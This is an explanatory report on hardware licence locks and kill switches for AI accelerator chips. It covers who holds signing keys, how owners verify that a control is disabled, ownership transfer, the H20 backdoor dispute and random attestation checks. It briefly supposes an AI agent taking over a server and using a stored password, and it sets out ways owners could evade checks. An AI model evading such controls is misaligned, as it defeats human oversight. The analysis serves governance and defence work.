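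Restarts would also be harder for owners. Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, and in the main design it then needs a licence that matches a new nonce, so licences obtained before the restart no longer work. The paper recommends licences that last for days, to give owners time to restore contact with the issuer by satellite or by carrying storage devices back and forth. But if the chips lose power while contact is down, they will stay off until the issuer can be reached. A faulty block could also stop a properly licensed chip, though according to the paper, chip designers can manage this risk as they do with other components.

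### From paper to silicon

Petrie estimated in 2024 that it would take three months to build a proof of concept in firmware and six months for a more robust version, which could be deployed within a year. Public documents suggested to him that the H100 already had the necessary security features, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie could still be right about the engineering, because a vendor has little reason to build a lock that its customers don't want and no law requires.

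New hardware would take longer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. The total would be five and a half to eight years, during which owners would go on using older chips.

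The closest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of Intel's server processors. It shows that a vendor can keep part of a chip locked after selling it. But a lock on a paid extra only has to be more trouble to break than the extra is worth, while a licence that controls the whole chip may have to resist a smuggling network or a government. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to resist well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware.

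*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a small working device, a gate placed between a processor and a simple AI accelerator. El-Hadedy built the gate in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A separate authority approves, encrypts and numbers each job. The gate checks the whole job before releasing it, and releases it only once. In tests on jobs from a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had changed or sent a second time. The check adds about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to one pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs.

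These results suggest that a chip could check approvals far more often than once a week without becoming much slower. They provide little evidence that the gate would stop a hostile owner. A reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so El-Hadedy has to assume that untrusted software can't reset or reconfigure it. He also excludes physical attacks. An owner trying to escape a regulator's control could attempt all three.

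*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a different approach, in which an outside monitor sends the GPU an authenticated command to stop or slow down. Forzani tested it in the circuit code of two GPU designs, not on manufactured chips. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area and takes about 1,376 cycles to check the command, or under a microsecond at 1.7 GHz.

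Forzani's switch is much quicker than an expiring licence, but it fails to act if the message doesn't arrive. Petrie chose licences because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. An owner stopping its own machines doesn't have that problem, and a direct command would usually serve it better. Forzani also tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences, but these turned out to be detectable. Owners would have good reason to object to a switch that works through hidden text.

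### Whose signature counts

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, states that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority. The same chip can serve very different purposes depending on who holds the key.

| Who holds the signing key | What the owner gains | Who can stop the chips | Main danger to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | Protection against theft | The owner | Losing the key disables the owner's own chips |
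| The vendor | Protection against theft, with no key to look after | The vendor, or a government that can give it orders | A dispute or failure at one company affects all its customers |
| A regulator | Perhaps permission to buy chips that export rules would otherwise bar | The regulator | Slow renewals, or refusal for political reasons |
| Several parties, of whom a set number must sign | Protection against refusal by one of them | Enough of them to prevent the required number from signing | Deadlock |

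An owner who holds the key needs to protect it, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could issue another licence and the chips would never run again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends storing the key in special hardware and keeping encrypted backups in several places. A large cloud company can manage that, but a university department might be more likely to lose the key than the chips.

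CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator issue licences. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide who gets one because they have a conflict of interest, since refusing a customer could bring bad publicity. He would let them distribute licences that a regulator has signed. In his scheme, the regulator might also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are used for, so that it gets a regular report with each renewal. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, has planned a bill to require licence checks on exported chips.

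If k of n parties must sign each licence, a thief needs k keys to forge one, and n − k + 1 parties must refuse to sign to stop the chips. With nine regulators and the two-thirds rule Petrie suggests, six must sign a licence and four can block it. A lower threshold makes a wrongful shutdown less likely but forgery easier.

The threshold also affects outages. Suppose each of five signatories is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the owner can't get a licence about 4.9% of the time. If any three will do, the figure falls to about 0.001%. The true risk would be higher, because a war or a large cyberattack could disable several signatories at once. Even so, requiring unanimity is a bad choice for anyone who depends on the chips.

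Ansari rates multi-party approval as speculative, the lowest of his four grades, and notes that no prototype exists. The obstacle is getting people to agree on who the signatories are and what should happen when one of them doesn't answer, not the mathematics of shared signatures.

In the firmware version, the vendor has power over all of these arrangements because it signs the firmware, which contains the public key that the chip trusts. It could release an update that replaces the owner's key with a regulator's, although the owner could decline to install it. With embedded blocks, the key is fixed at manufacture, so the vendor can't change it later and the owner can't choose it. The paper suggests different keys for different batches, so a buyer who orders a whole batch might get chips wired for its own key. Smaller owners would need blocks that accept a key after delivery. That is not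 the paper's preferred design, because someone could load the wrong key, by accident or deliberately.

### An anti-theft lock with a different key

A company might hold its own signing key and renew its chips' licences automatically every week. If thieves take a server, the company stops renewing. With the firmware version, the thieves can use any unopened licences stored on the chips, perhaps two weeks' worth, and then the hardware is useless to them. With embedded blocks, they can't use the chips at all, because the chips lost their allowance when they were unplugged. In a later publication, CNAS (2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps deter theft while putting the customer's security and privacy first.

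If a regulator holds the key, the circuit and the countdown work the same way, but they can now stop the company from using its own chips, as they stopped thieves before. CNAS would use the mechanism against owners who acquired chips in breach of an export agreement or who refuse legally required verification. Petrie would also let regulators delay licences more broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. Al Ramiah and colleagues would approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them when risks are high. In such an emergency, owners who had broken no rule would lose the use of their chips. Reber's objection to a single point of failure applies to this third-party off-switch, and the only mitigation is that chips would keep running for the days or weeks until their licences ran out.

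### Retiring the licence check for good

An owner might accept a licence check while an export condition or a finance agreement is in force, but want to remove the check afterwards. Both of Petrie's designs are meant to prevent owners from running chips without approval, so designers would have to add a way to remove the check.

The vendor could try to free a chip from renewals by issuing one very large licence. Ten years at 1.7 GHz is about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ cycles, which only requires a larger number in the same file. But the chip would lose the remaining allowance the first time it was turned off. The vendor could instead release firmware without the licence check, but unless that firmware was tied to particular identity numbers, it would also unlock smuggled chips of the same model.

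A signed retirement order that names one chip would be more workable for the firmware version. The firmware would check the order the same way it checks a licence, then burn a fuse reserved for this purpose. At every later start, it would detect the burnt fuse and skip the licence check. This would need only one fuse per chip and very little new code.

Embedded blocks make retirement harder. If they all relied on one shared "retired" signal, an attacker could try to fake it, and the chip would again have the single weak point that the design was meant to remove. Each block would therefore need its own fuse and a separate signed order. The paper describes a variant with about 2,000 bits of permanent memory in every block, enough for daily licences over five years, so adding one more bit should be feasible. As a last resort, for instance if it was closing down, the issuer could publish its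 private key. Owners could then sign their own licences indefinitely, but so could anyone with a stolen chip that accepts the same key.

It also matters who signs the retirement order. If the owner can sign it alone, the owner can remove the lock, and so could a thief with the owner's key. If only the issuer can sign it, the owner has to trust that the issuer will keep its promise and will still exist when the lock is due to be retired. The owner and issuer could agree on a date at the time of sale and leave a signed order with an escrow agent, an independent party who would release it on that date.

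Even then, the owner could not fully rely on the firmware version. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, but the vendor can replace the firmware that reads it with firmware that ignores it.

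## How an owner can check that a disabled control is really off

An owner usually turns off a control through a menu or command in the vendor's own software, which then shows the control as "disabled". That status could be wrong because of a bug, because the setting covers only part of the control, or because the vendor is lying. Even if it is right, a later update could turn the control back on. The burnt fuse described above has the same weaknesses if ordinary firmware reads it.

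In 1999, privacy groups called for a boycott of Intel's Pentium III processor because it had a serial number that programs could read, and websites might use the number to track people. Intel responded with a small program to hide the number, which it said would stay hidden until the computer restarted. Within weeks, the German computer magazine *c't* reported that other software could make the number readable again without the user's knowledge. Intel left the feature out of its next processor, the Pentium 4.

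An owner who wants better evidence than a menu setting can look for a physical connection, a fuse, published source code, an independent audit or a second signature on the firmware.

### Jumpers and fuses

A jumper is a small removable connector that joins two pins on a circuit board. If a control gets its power or its signal through the jumper, removing the jumper disables the control, and no software can put the jumper back. The owner can see that it is missing. A missing jumper is much weaker evidence if the jumper only sends a signal to the firmware, which may ignore it. Both arrangements look the same from the outside, so the owner needs a circuit diagram and an engineer who can confirm that the board matches it.

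Jumpers suit controls on the server board, such as the management controller's network connection. They are less useful for a control inside an accelerator, where there is no exposed wire to disconnect. If opening a server and moving the jumper takes five minutes, a company with 128 servers needs more than ten hours. But because the jumpers have to be moved by hand, an attacker on the network can't put them back.

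Burning a fuse inside the chip doesn't require opening the server. A fuse that directly disconnects a circuit disables that circuit for good. More often, code reads the fuse and acts on it. If that code is in read-only memory, a firmware update can't make the chip ignore the fuse.

Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips, has a fuse that turns off the check preventing the chip from running out-of-date firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, now maintains it. According to the *Caliptra* boot-code specification, the permanent code includes the fuse's state in its measurements, which the chip can report through attestation. An owner can therefore confirm that the check is off without relying on a menu. The owner still has to trust the circuits, because seeing the fuse directly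 would mean taking the chip apart under a microscope.

### Published code and independent audits

An owner can search source code for a hidden switch, but this only helps if the chip runs that code. Reproducible builds help the owner check this. The vendor publishes the code and the exact tools it used to compile it. The owner recompiles the code and should get a file that matches the vendor's bit for bit, then compares the file's digital fingerprint with the one the chip reports for its firmware.

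The owner has to repeat the code review for every release and trust whoever does it. A skilled programmer could disguise a switch as an ordinary bug.

Circuits are harder to check than code, because an owner can recompile firmware and compare the result but can't do the same with a chip. The project's main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, calls for open firmware and an open circuit design, which chipmakers are expected to use unmodified. But it does not cover how a factory turns the design into silicon or how testing companies set up the finished chips. The root of trust is also only a small part of an accelerator, and the vendor may keep the rest secret.

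An independent laboratory can examine designs that the vendor won't publish. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft. The review's goals included checking that nobody could silently leave a measurement out of the chip's records, and assessing the defences against attackers who cause electrical faults. Both affect whether an owner can believe a report that a control is off. But an audit applies only to the version examined, and the laboratory often works for the vendor or a large customer.

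Looking for a hidden circuit may destroy the chip, so laboratories have to take samples. If a fraction q of the chips in a delivery contain the circuit and the laboratory takes n chips apart, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, assuming that it always recognises the circuit. If one chip in 100 has the circuit, the laboratory needs 299 chips for a 95% chance. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about $9 million. If someone has altered a single chip out of 10,000, a sample of 299 would find it only 3% of the time. If the vendor puts the circuit in every chip, the laboratory needs to take apart only one.

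### Firmware that needs two signatures

A jumper or an audit can help show that a control is off today. Owner-signed firmware protects against later changes. The chip accepts new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it, so the vendor can't restore the control by itself.

A Caliptra firmware package contains the firmware, both parties' public keys, their signatures, and a table with a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. When the power comes on, the chip does the following, according to the CHIPS Alliance:

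1. It starts running code from permanent memory.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the vendor's list of keys and compares it with the one in its fuses. If they differ, the start fails. It also rejects any vendor key that other fuses mark as revoked.
3. It compares the owner's keys with a stored fingerprint in the same way.
4. It checks the vendor's signatures on the package's header, and then the owner's signatures on the same header. Each party signs once with a conventional algorithm and once with an algorithm that should resist quantum computers, so the chip checks four signatures.
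5. It checks the table against a fingerprint in the header, and each piece of firmware against its fingerprint in the table. Changing any piece makes the start fail.
6. It rejects firmware older than the minimum version in its fuses, unless someone has disabled this check.
7. It starts the firmware and remembers the owner's keys until the next full start. Any update in the meantime must use the same owner's keys.

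Suppose a vendor releases firmware without a licence check, and the vendor and owner both sign it. If the vendor later writes a version that restores the check, the chip won't run it until the owner signs that too. The owner should also make sure the minimum firmware version the chip accepts goes up. Otherwise someone could reinstall the old firmware, which has the licence check and two valid signatures.

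Under dual signing, an owner can't remove a control alone, because the vendor also has to sign the firmware that lacks it. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the owner may also be approving a switch that it can't see, although it will know that the firmware hasn't changed since it was signed.

Step 3 also depends on fuses for the owner's key, which the main specification lets chipmakers leave out. If the chip has no stored fingerprint to compare, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware package at each full start. Someone could then supply a different "owner" key by swapping in another package signed by the vendor. Caliptra reports which key it used, but the real owner would have to check the report to notice. Buyers should ask whether a chip has these fuses and whether their own key is in them.

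OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes another open root of trust, which divides signing authority by stage instead of requiring two signatures on the same code. The chip's creator signs an early stage of the start-up code, and the current owner signs the next. Owners can change their own stage without asking the creator, but the creator's code runs first.

| Method | What it can prove | What the owner still has to trust | Can someone undo it? |
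|---|---|---|---|
| Menu setting | The software shows "disabled" | The vendor's software, and any program that can change the setting | Yes, often remotely |
| Jumper | A connection is open | The circuit diagram | Yes, at the server |
| One-time fuse | The chip has changed permanently | The circuit or code that reads the fuse | No, but new firmware may be able to ignore it |
| Open source with reproducible builds | The firmware matches the published code | The hardware, and the people who read the code | Yes, with an update, so the owner has to check each one |
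| Independent audit | Specialists found no switch in what they examined | The laboratory and its choice of samples | Yes, with an update or a different batch of chips |
| Vendor and owner signatures | The firmware has the approval of both | The contents of the firmware, and the root of trust | Yes, with both keys, or through a vendor override if the chip has one |

### When the owner sells the hardware

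If an owner burns its key into a chip's fuses, the chip will only run firmware that the first owner has signed, so it will be almost useless to anyone else. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* argues that this pushes companies to scrap servers that other people could use, or to weaken the security to sell them.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, has a specification for transferring ownership without permanent keys. Hillier and Zhang, who work for NVIDIA, wrote it. The owner installs two public keys. One checks firmware, and the other, called the locking key, controls changes of ownership. The owner keeps the matching private keys away from the server. A sale then goes like this:

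1. The seller asks the chip for a random number.
2. The seller signs the number with the private half of the locking key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature, erases the locking key and moves the firmware key to temporary memory.
4. The seller turns off the power, which erases the firmware key too. The chip is now in its default state and relies on the vendor's signature alone.
5. The buyer installs its own keys and locks them.

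The buyer and the seller never have to exchange keys, and neither needs the vendor's permission. The drawback is that, while the chip is in its default state, whoever installs a key first becomes its owner, even a criminal who intercepts the server on its way to the buyer. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk and rely on attestation and recovery procedures to limit the damage.

In Caliptra's version, each change of state uses up one fuse bit. A chip with 64 fuse bits, for instance, could have 32 owners who each lock and unlock it once, so resale is unlikely to use up all the bits.

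The vendor can also return a chip to its default state without the owner's consent. This override is meant for repairs and for helping owners who have lost their locking key. But a vendor could use it to remove the owner's key and then install firmware that the owner never approved. The vendor would first have to get its commands to the chip, perhaps through the management controller, and an owner who checked the chip's reports would see that the key was gone. The specification allows vendors to let owners disable the override when they lock the chip, but doesn't require it. An owner who disables the override and then loses the locking key may have a chip that nobody can repair.

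A seller may also keep the ability to take back control of a device. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) describes a scheme in which the device records whether its previous owner can do this. That ability helps if a handover goes wrong, but a buyer should make sure that the seller no longer has it. The IBM paper uses "owner" for whoever decides which firmware a device may run, even if that party never bought it. Its example is a handover between two fictional states that distrust each other.

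Separate Open Compute Project guidance on secure boot says designs should permit a complete transfer of control, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. An owner with that power could remove a control without the vendor's help. The group's *Open Platform Firmware* project similarly aims to let owners change their servers' firmware, and since March 2021 servers have had to support it to earn the group's badge.

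### What happened with PCs

Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and records which software the computer has started. In the early 2000s, critics feared that software and media companies would use it to control what people did with their own computers. The industry responded by making it optional. PCs with TPM 1.2 usually shipped with it turned off, and turning it on required "physical presence", which normally meant that someone had to press a key while the computer was starting.

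Requiring someone to press a key at the machine is a good defence against a distant attacker, vendor or government. But on many PCs the firmware checked for the key press, so the owner still had to trust the firmware. The requirement is also weaker in a data centre, because the firmware may not be able to distinguish a key pressed at the server from one sent through the management controller. A rule for AI servers would have to require a physical button or jumper that the controller can't operate.

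In 2012 the German government published demands for trusted computing, the family of technologies that includes the TPM. It wanted owners to have full control of the security components in their devices. The components should be off at delivery, and owners should be able to turn them off again later without losing unrelated functions. Without that last condition, owners may have a working off setting but be unable to use it because other software won't run without the control.

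In 2013 Germany's federal information security office warned that using Windows 8 with the newer TPM 2.0 meant some loss of control over the operating system and the hardware. PCs with TPM 2.0 generally shipped with it turned on, and in 2021 Microsoft made it an official requirement for Windows 11. Many owners can still turn it off, but their computers then no longer meet Microsoft's requirements.

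Whether an owner can turn a control off can depend on the vendor's rules. Secure Boot, for example, blocks operating systems without an approved signature. For Windows 8 certification, Microsoft required manufacturers of x86 PCs to let a person at the machine turn Secure Boot off and install other keys. It forbade manufacturers of ARM devices to let users turn it off, although the technology was much the same. With Windows 10, Microsoft let manufacturers decide whether to include the off setting on x86 PCs.

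Banning owners of ARM devices from turning off the lock didn't guarantee that it stayed on either. In 2016 two researchers reported that Microsoft had accidentally released a signed file that could switch off the checks on locked devices. Before the leak, the file had been available to Microsoft but not to the owners.

PC owners could check that Secure Boot was really off by disabling it and trying to start an unsigned operating system. The same kind of test works for any lock that blocks something visible. But an off-switch has no visible effect until somebody triggers it. Before then, a chip with a working switch behaves the same as a chip without one.

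### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 accelerator for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The regulator required NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting material, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

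The regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion of the H20. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator didn't name the experts. Neither reason was evidence that the H20 contained such a function, but both made the suspicion understandable.

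NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Within days, it published a blog post against kill switches. The post lists independent validation among the requirements of good security, but it doesn't cite any independent examination of the H20.

The summons was not itself a penalty, but Geopolitechs saw it as a possible first step towards a formal cybersecurity review like the one that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, failed in May 2023. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of buying them. The pressure over the H20 was less formal. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially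 for government or national security work.

The United States later allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Its January 2026 rules required a third party in the United States to test the chips' performance and security, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Such a test would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer worried about American interference. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that NVIDIA had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China, without explaining why. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, so it is unclear how much the fear of hidden switches contributed.

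### Why NVIDIA could not simply prove it

No single test could prove NVIDIA's claim that its chips had no working off-switch, although finding one would have disproved it. Suppose a chip stops when it receives a secret 64-bit number. A laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The switch could also wait for a particular date, in which case no message would trigger it in the laboratory.

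Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about foreign chips and recommended watching for abnormal network traffic. Such monitoring might expose a chip that sends data, but not one that sends nothing while it waits for a command.

NVIDIA could have backed up its word by publishing the H20's firmware with reproducible builds, or by letting a laboratory that both sides trusted examine the code. If the hardware supported owner keys, Chinese customers could have held them, so that NVIDIA couldn't change the firmware without those keys. These steps would have made a switch in the firmware much less likely, but they would not have ruled out one in the circuits. To let Chinese inspectors check the circuits, NVIDIA would have had to show its most valuable designs to a government that wants to replace its products. The inspectors would then have had to confirm that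 the finished chips matched those designs.

Ordinary products sometimes contain undocumented functions. In 2017 the security company Positive Technologies found a hidden setting that disabled most of Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor built into Intel's PC chipsets. Intel said it had added the setting for computer makers whose customers were in a US government security programme. Intel had sold the chips widely without telling ordinary customers about the setting, although it was not a backdoor and many owners would have been glad to have it.

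In *flexHEG*, the AI safety researcher Davidad sets out what a hardware lock would need before both owners and governments could trust it. He accepts that a government may use the lock to block some computations, but only under published rules and with no secret way to shut down the owner's machines. The lock must also be unable to spy on the owner covertly, whatever firmware it later receives. He wants it to work on a computer with a one-way connection, which physically lets data in but not out. An owner can check such a connection without trusting the chip, and it would prevent covert reporting over the network, but a secret shutdown command could still come in.

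## What a lock is worth when its owner can disable it

People put locks on AI hardware to stop thieves and intruders, to contain accidents and runaway software, or to prevent the owner from misusing the machine. A lock the owner can disable may work well against thieves and runaway software, because neither has the owner's authority to turn it off. It can't stop a determined owner, but it may ensure that other people find out the owner has disabled it.

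### Thieves, runaway software and accidents

An anti-theft lock has to stay on while a thief has the machine, so disabling it must require something the thief lacks, such as a password or a private key. A jumper won't work because the thief can move it too.

Runaway software poses the reverse problem, because an AI agent that has taken over a server may find a password stored there but can't open the case and move a jumper. An owner worried about both problems could require a key as well as a physical action. A dishonest employee may be able to supply both, which is a reason to also require a second person's approval.

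Owners sometimes turn locks off for maintenance or testing. If a lock is off 2% of the time and accidents happen at random, it will miss 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to disable a lock when they are trying something unusual, and accidents are more likely then.

### What happened when phones got locks

Smartphones offer a precedent for a compulsory lock that its user can turn off. In 2014 California passed a law, SB 962, that covers phones manufactured from July 2015 and sold in the state. The California Business and Professions Code, in *2017 California Code* (2017), requires each phone to come with a lock that can block calls (except emergency calls), messages and internet access for anyone but an authorised user. The phone must prompt its user to enable the lock during setup, and the lock must survive a factory reset. Anyone who knowingly sells a phone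 without it may have to pay $500 to $2,500 per phone.

Only the authorised user, or someone that user has chosen, may refuse the lock or disable it, and they may do so at any time. If a government agency asks to use the lock to cut off someone's service, a separate California law on interrupting communications applies.

Phone theft was already falling before the law took effect. *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (Williams, 2015) reported that iPhone thefts and robberies had fallen by 40% in San Francisco between 2013 and 2014, and by 25% in New York. It also reported that thefts of smartphones from people in London had fallen by 40% in a year. *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (Consumer Reports, 2015) estimated from surveys that Americans had 3.1 million phones stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, but warned that the two surveys had used slightly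 different methods.

If a lock caused these falls, it was probably the one that Apple added voluntarily in September 2013. Even that is uncertain, because all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% over the same period. Relative to that general decline, iPhone thefts fell by about 23% (0.60 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.77) and smartphone thefts by only 6%. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Kill switch' tech cut iPhone thefts by 40 percent in San Francisco* also reported that nearly twice as many Americans had smartphones stolen in 2013 as in 2012, so the starting year was unusually bad and some fall might have followed anyway. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) gives the same iPhone percentages for the 12 months after Apple's lock arrived, so it is unclear exactly which months the police compared.

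Comparing brands is a better test, because Apple and Samsung owners in the same city have the same police and the same thieves. In London, the theft rate for Apple phones was roughly double Samsung's before a software update added Apple's lock. Within 100 days it had fallen to about 1.5 times Samsung's, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Stop thief how data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (2014).

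Some thieves may have switched brands. In San Francisco, Apple thefts fell by 38% while Samsung thefts rose by 12%. But *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) points out that thieves there still overwhelmingly took Apple phones. If they had been stealing 1,000 iPhones for every 200 Samsungs, these changes would mean 380 fewer iPhones and only 24 more Samsungs. Apple's lock probably reduced theft, though by less than the headline 40%.

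A lock like this deters thieves only if enough people use it, since a thief usually can't tell which phones are locked. Suppose a stolen phone sells for $300 unlocked and $50 locked. If one owner in five uses the lock, the average stolen phone is worth $250 to the thief. If nine in ten use it, the average is $75, and even the owners who opted out are safer. It therefore matters a great deal whether the lock is on by default. In the 2015 Consumer Reports survey, only 46% of phone owners had set a screen lock with a four-digit PIN or anything stronger.

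Locked phones can still be worth stealing. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* describes a sample of more than 4,000 iPhones stolen in one year. The lock was on for 70% of them, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad. So at least 54% (70 + 84 − 100) were locked and still reconnected. Connecting doesn't prove that anyone could use the phone, but someone thought it was worth shipping abroad and turning on.

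A similar lock on accelerators might deter burglars somewhat. It would do nothing about smuggling, because an owner who wants to sell to a banned buyer can unlock the chip first.

### How outsiders can see that a lock is on

An owner who can secretly disable a lock has little reason to respect it. If outsiders can see the change, the owner may face questions, a fine or the loss of a contract. A signed attestation from the hardware can make the change visible. NVIDIA describes its version as follows:

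1. A program on the server asks the GPU for measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
2. The GPU signs the measurements using a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root of trust.
3. The program sends them over a secure connection to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA produced when it built the firmware.
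5. The service returns a pass or a fail.

NVIDIA's monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, runs this check daily or on demand. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips.

In a well-designed check, the chip also signs a new random number from the verifier, so an owner can't disable the lock and keep sending an old report.

Passing the check shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU had approved firmware and settings at that moment. It does not show that a lock was on, unless the measurements include the lock's setting and only "on" matches the reference values. This could be a problem for an optional lock, because the GPU may pass either way if NVIDIA considers both settings legitimate. Passing also doesn't show which program the GPU was running or what happened earlier.

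An owner with 1,200 GPUs could also register only 1,000 and run the other 200 without a lock. To detect this, an outsider needs a separate count of the GPUs, perhaps from sales records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method called compute accounting. The owner proves how much computing each job used, and that the jobs and idle time add up to the data centre's full capacity, which rules out a secret job on the registered chips.

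The outsider should also receive the signed measurements directly, because an owner who downloads a report of the results from NVIDIA could edit it before passing it on.

Physical tampering could undermine the measurements. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, noted that NVIDIA did not then claim that its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical attacks. They thought software checks backed by existing hardware might be good enough for regulation within one country, where an owner would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat them. They saw such checks between rival states as a stopgap while better hardware was developed.

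A failed check doesn't prove that the owner cheated, because the firmware may just be out of date. If one check in 1,000 fails by mistake, an owner of 10,000 GPUs that are each checked once a day would have about ten false alarms a day.

### The chance of being caught

Suppose an inspector checks a chip at random moments, r times a day on average, and the owner turns the lock off for d days. If we divide those d days into n short intervals, the chance of a check in any one interval is about rd/n, so the chance of no check in any of them is about (1 − rd/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rd), the probability that no check happens while the lock is off.

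| Average checks per day | One-hour gap unseen | Six-hour gap unseen | One-day gap unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| 4 | 85% | 37% | 2% |
| 24 | 37% | 0.25% | Almost never |

Large training runs last for weeks, so one random check a day would almost certainly catch an owner who left the lock off throughout. Stealing a model takes much less time. Without a limit on outgoing traffic, someone could send a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. If the lock were off only for that long, even 24 random checks a day would miss it about 80% of the time.

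Splitting the time into several gaps doesn't help the owner, because the chance of getting caught depends on the total. Ten six-hour gaps add up to two and a half days, and one check a day would have only an 8% chance of missing them all.

These figures depend on the owner being unable to predict the next check. If it always comes at nine in the morning, the owner can turn the lock off at five past nine and back on before nine the next day without ever being caught. NVIDIA's on-demand checks could be unpredictable if the outsider triggers them, but not if the owner does.

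The inspector also needs a rule for chips that stop reporting, or the owner could hide a disabled lock by disconnecting the chip. For hardware that detects tampering, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that miss one. Genuine network failures would also trigger some of these investigations.

A counter inside the chip would be much stronger than frequent checks. It would go up by one each time anyone disabled the lock, and nobody could turn it back. The chip would include the count in its signed measurements. If the count was 14 in March and 15 in April, the inspector would know that someone had disabled the lock in between, even if only for a minute. The owner could explain that it was for a repair, but the count wouldn't show what the chip did while the lock was off. An owner with something to hide could also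 report the chip lost or broken.

### When it pays to leave the lock on

An owner who cares only about money will leave the lock on if p × F > G, where p is the probability of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from turning the lock off. Suppose six hours without the lock are worth $100,000. With one random check a day, p is about 22%, so the penalty has to exceed $452,000. With 24 checks a day, it only has to exceed about $100,250.

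False alarms raise the penalty needed for deterrence. If an honest owner has a probability q of being wrongly penalised, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × F > G. With one check a day and a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty, the penalty must exceed about $584,000. Honest owners would expect to lose $29,000 each, which would give them a good reason to refuse the lock.

No fine can take more from a company than it has, so a large enough gain will outweigh any financial penalty. Cutting off the company's supply of new chips might deter it more. The penalty also has to be credible, and a regulator may be reluctant to punish a company that its own government depends on.

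Petrie and colleagues summarise a similar calculation for states deciding whether to break an agreement on AI. In their model, the agreement is stable under three conditions. Other states must detect cheating early enough to limit the cheater's chance of winning a race for dominance to 75% or less. Developing AI without coordination must carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Victory must be worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

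A simpler calculation gives almost the same threshold. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth about the same as keeping the agreement (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01). But the result depends heavily on how much a government values victory. One that values it at three times the existing balance would gain by cheating even if early detection cut its chance of winning to 50% (0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35), so better attestation alone would not deter it.

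### Locks that an owner can promise not to remove

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would go beyond detection by letting an owner give up, for a fixed time, the ability to disable a lock. Outsiders could verify this commitment. Davidad devised the original version, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on the idea in 2025.

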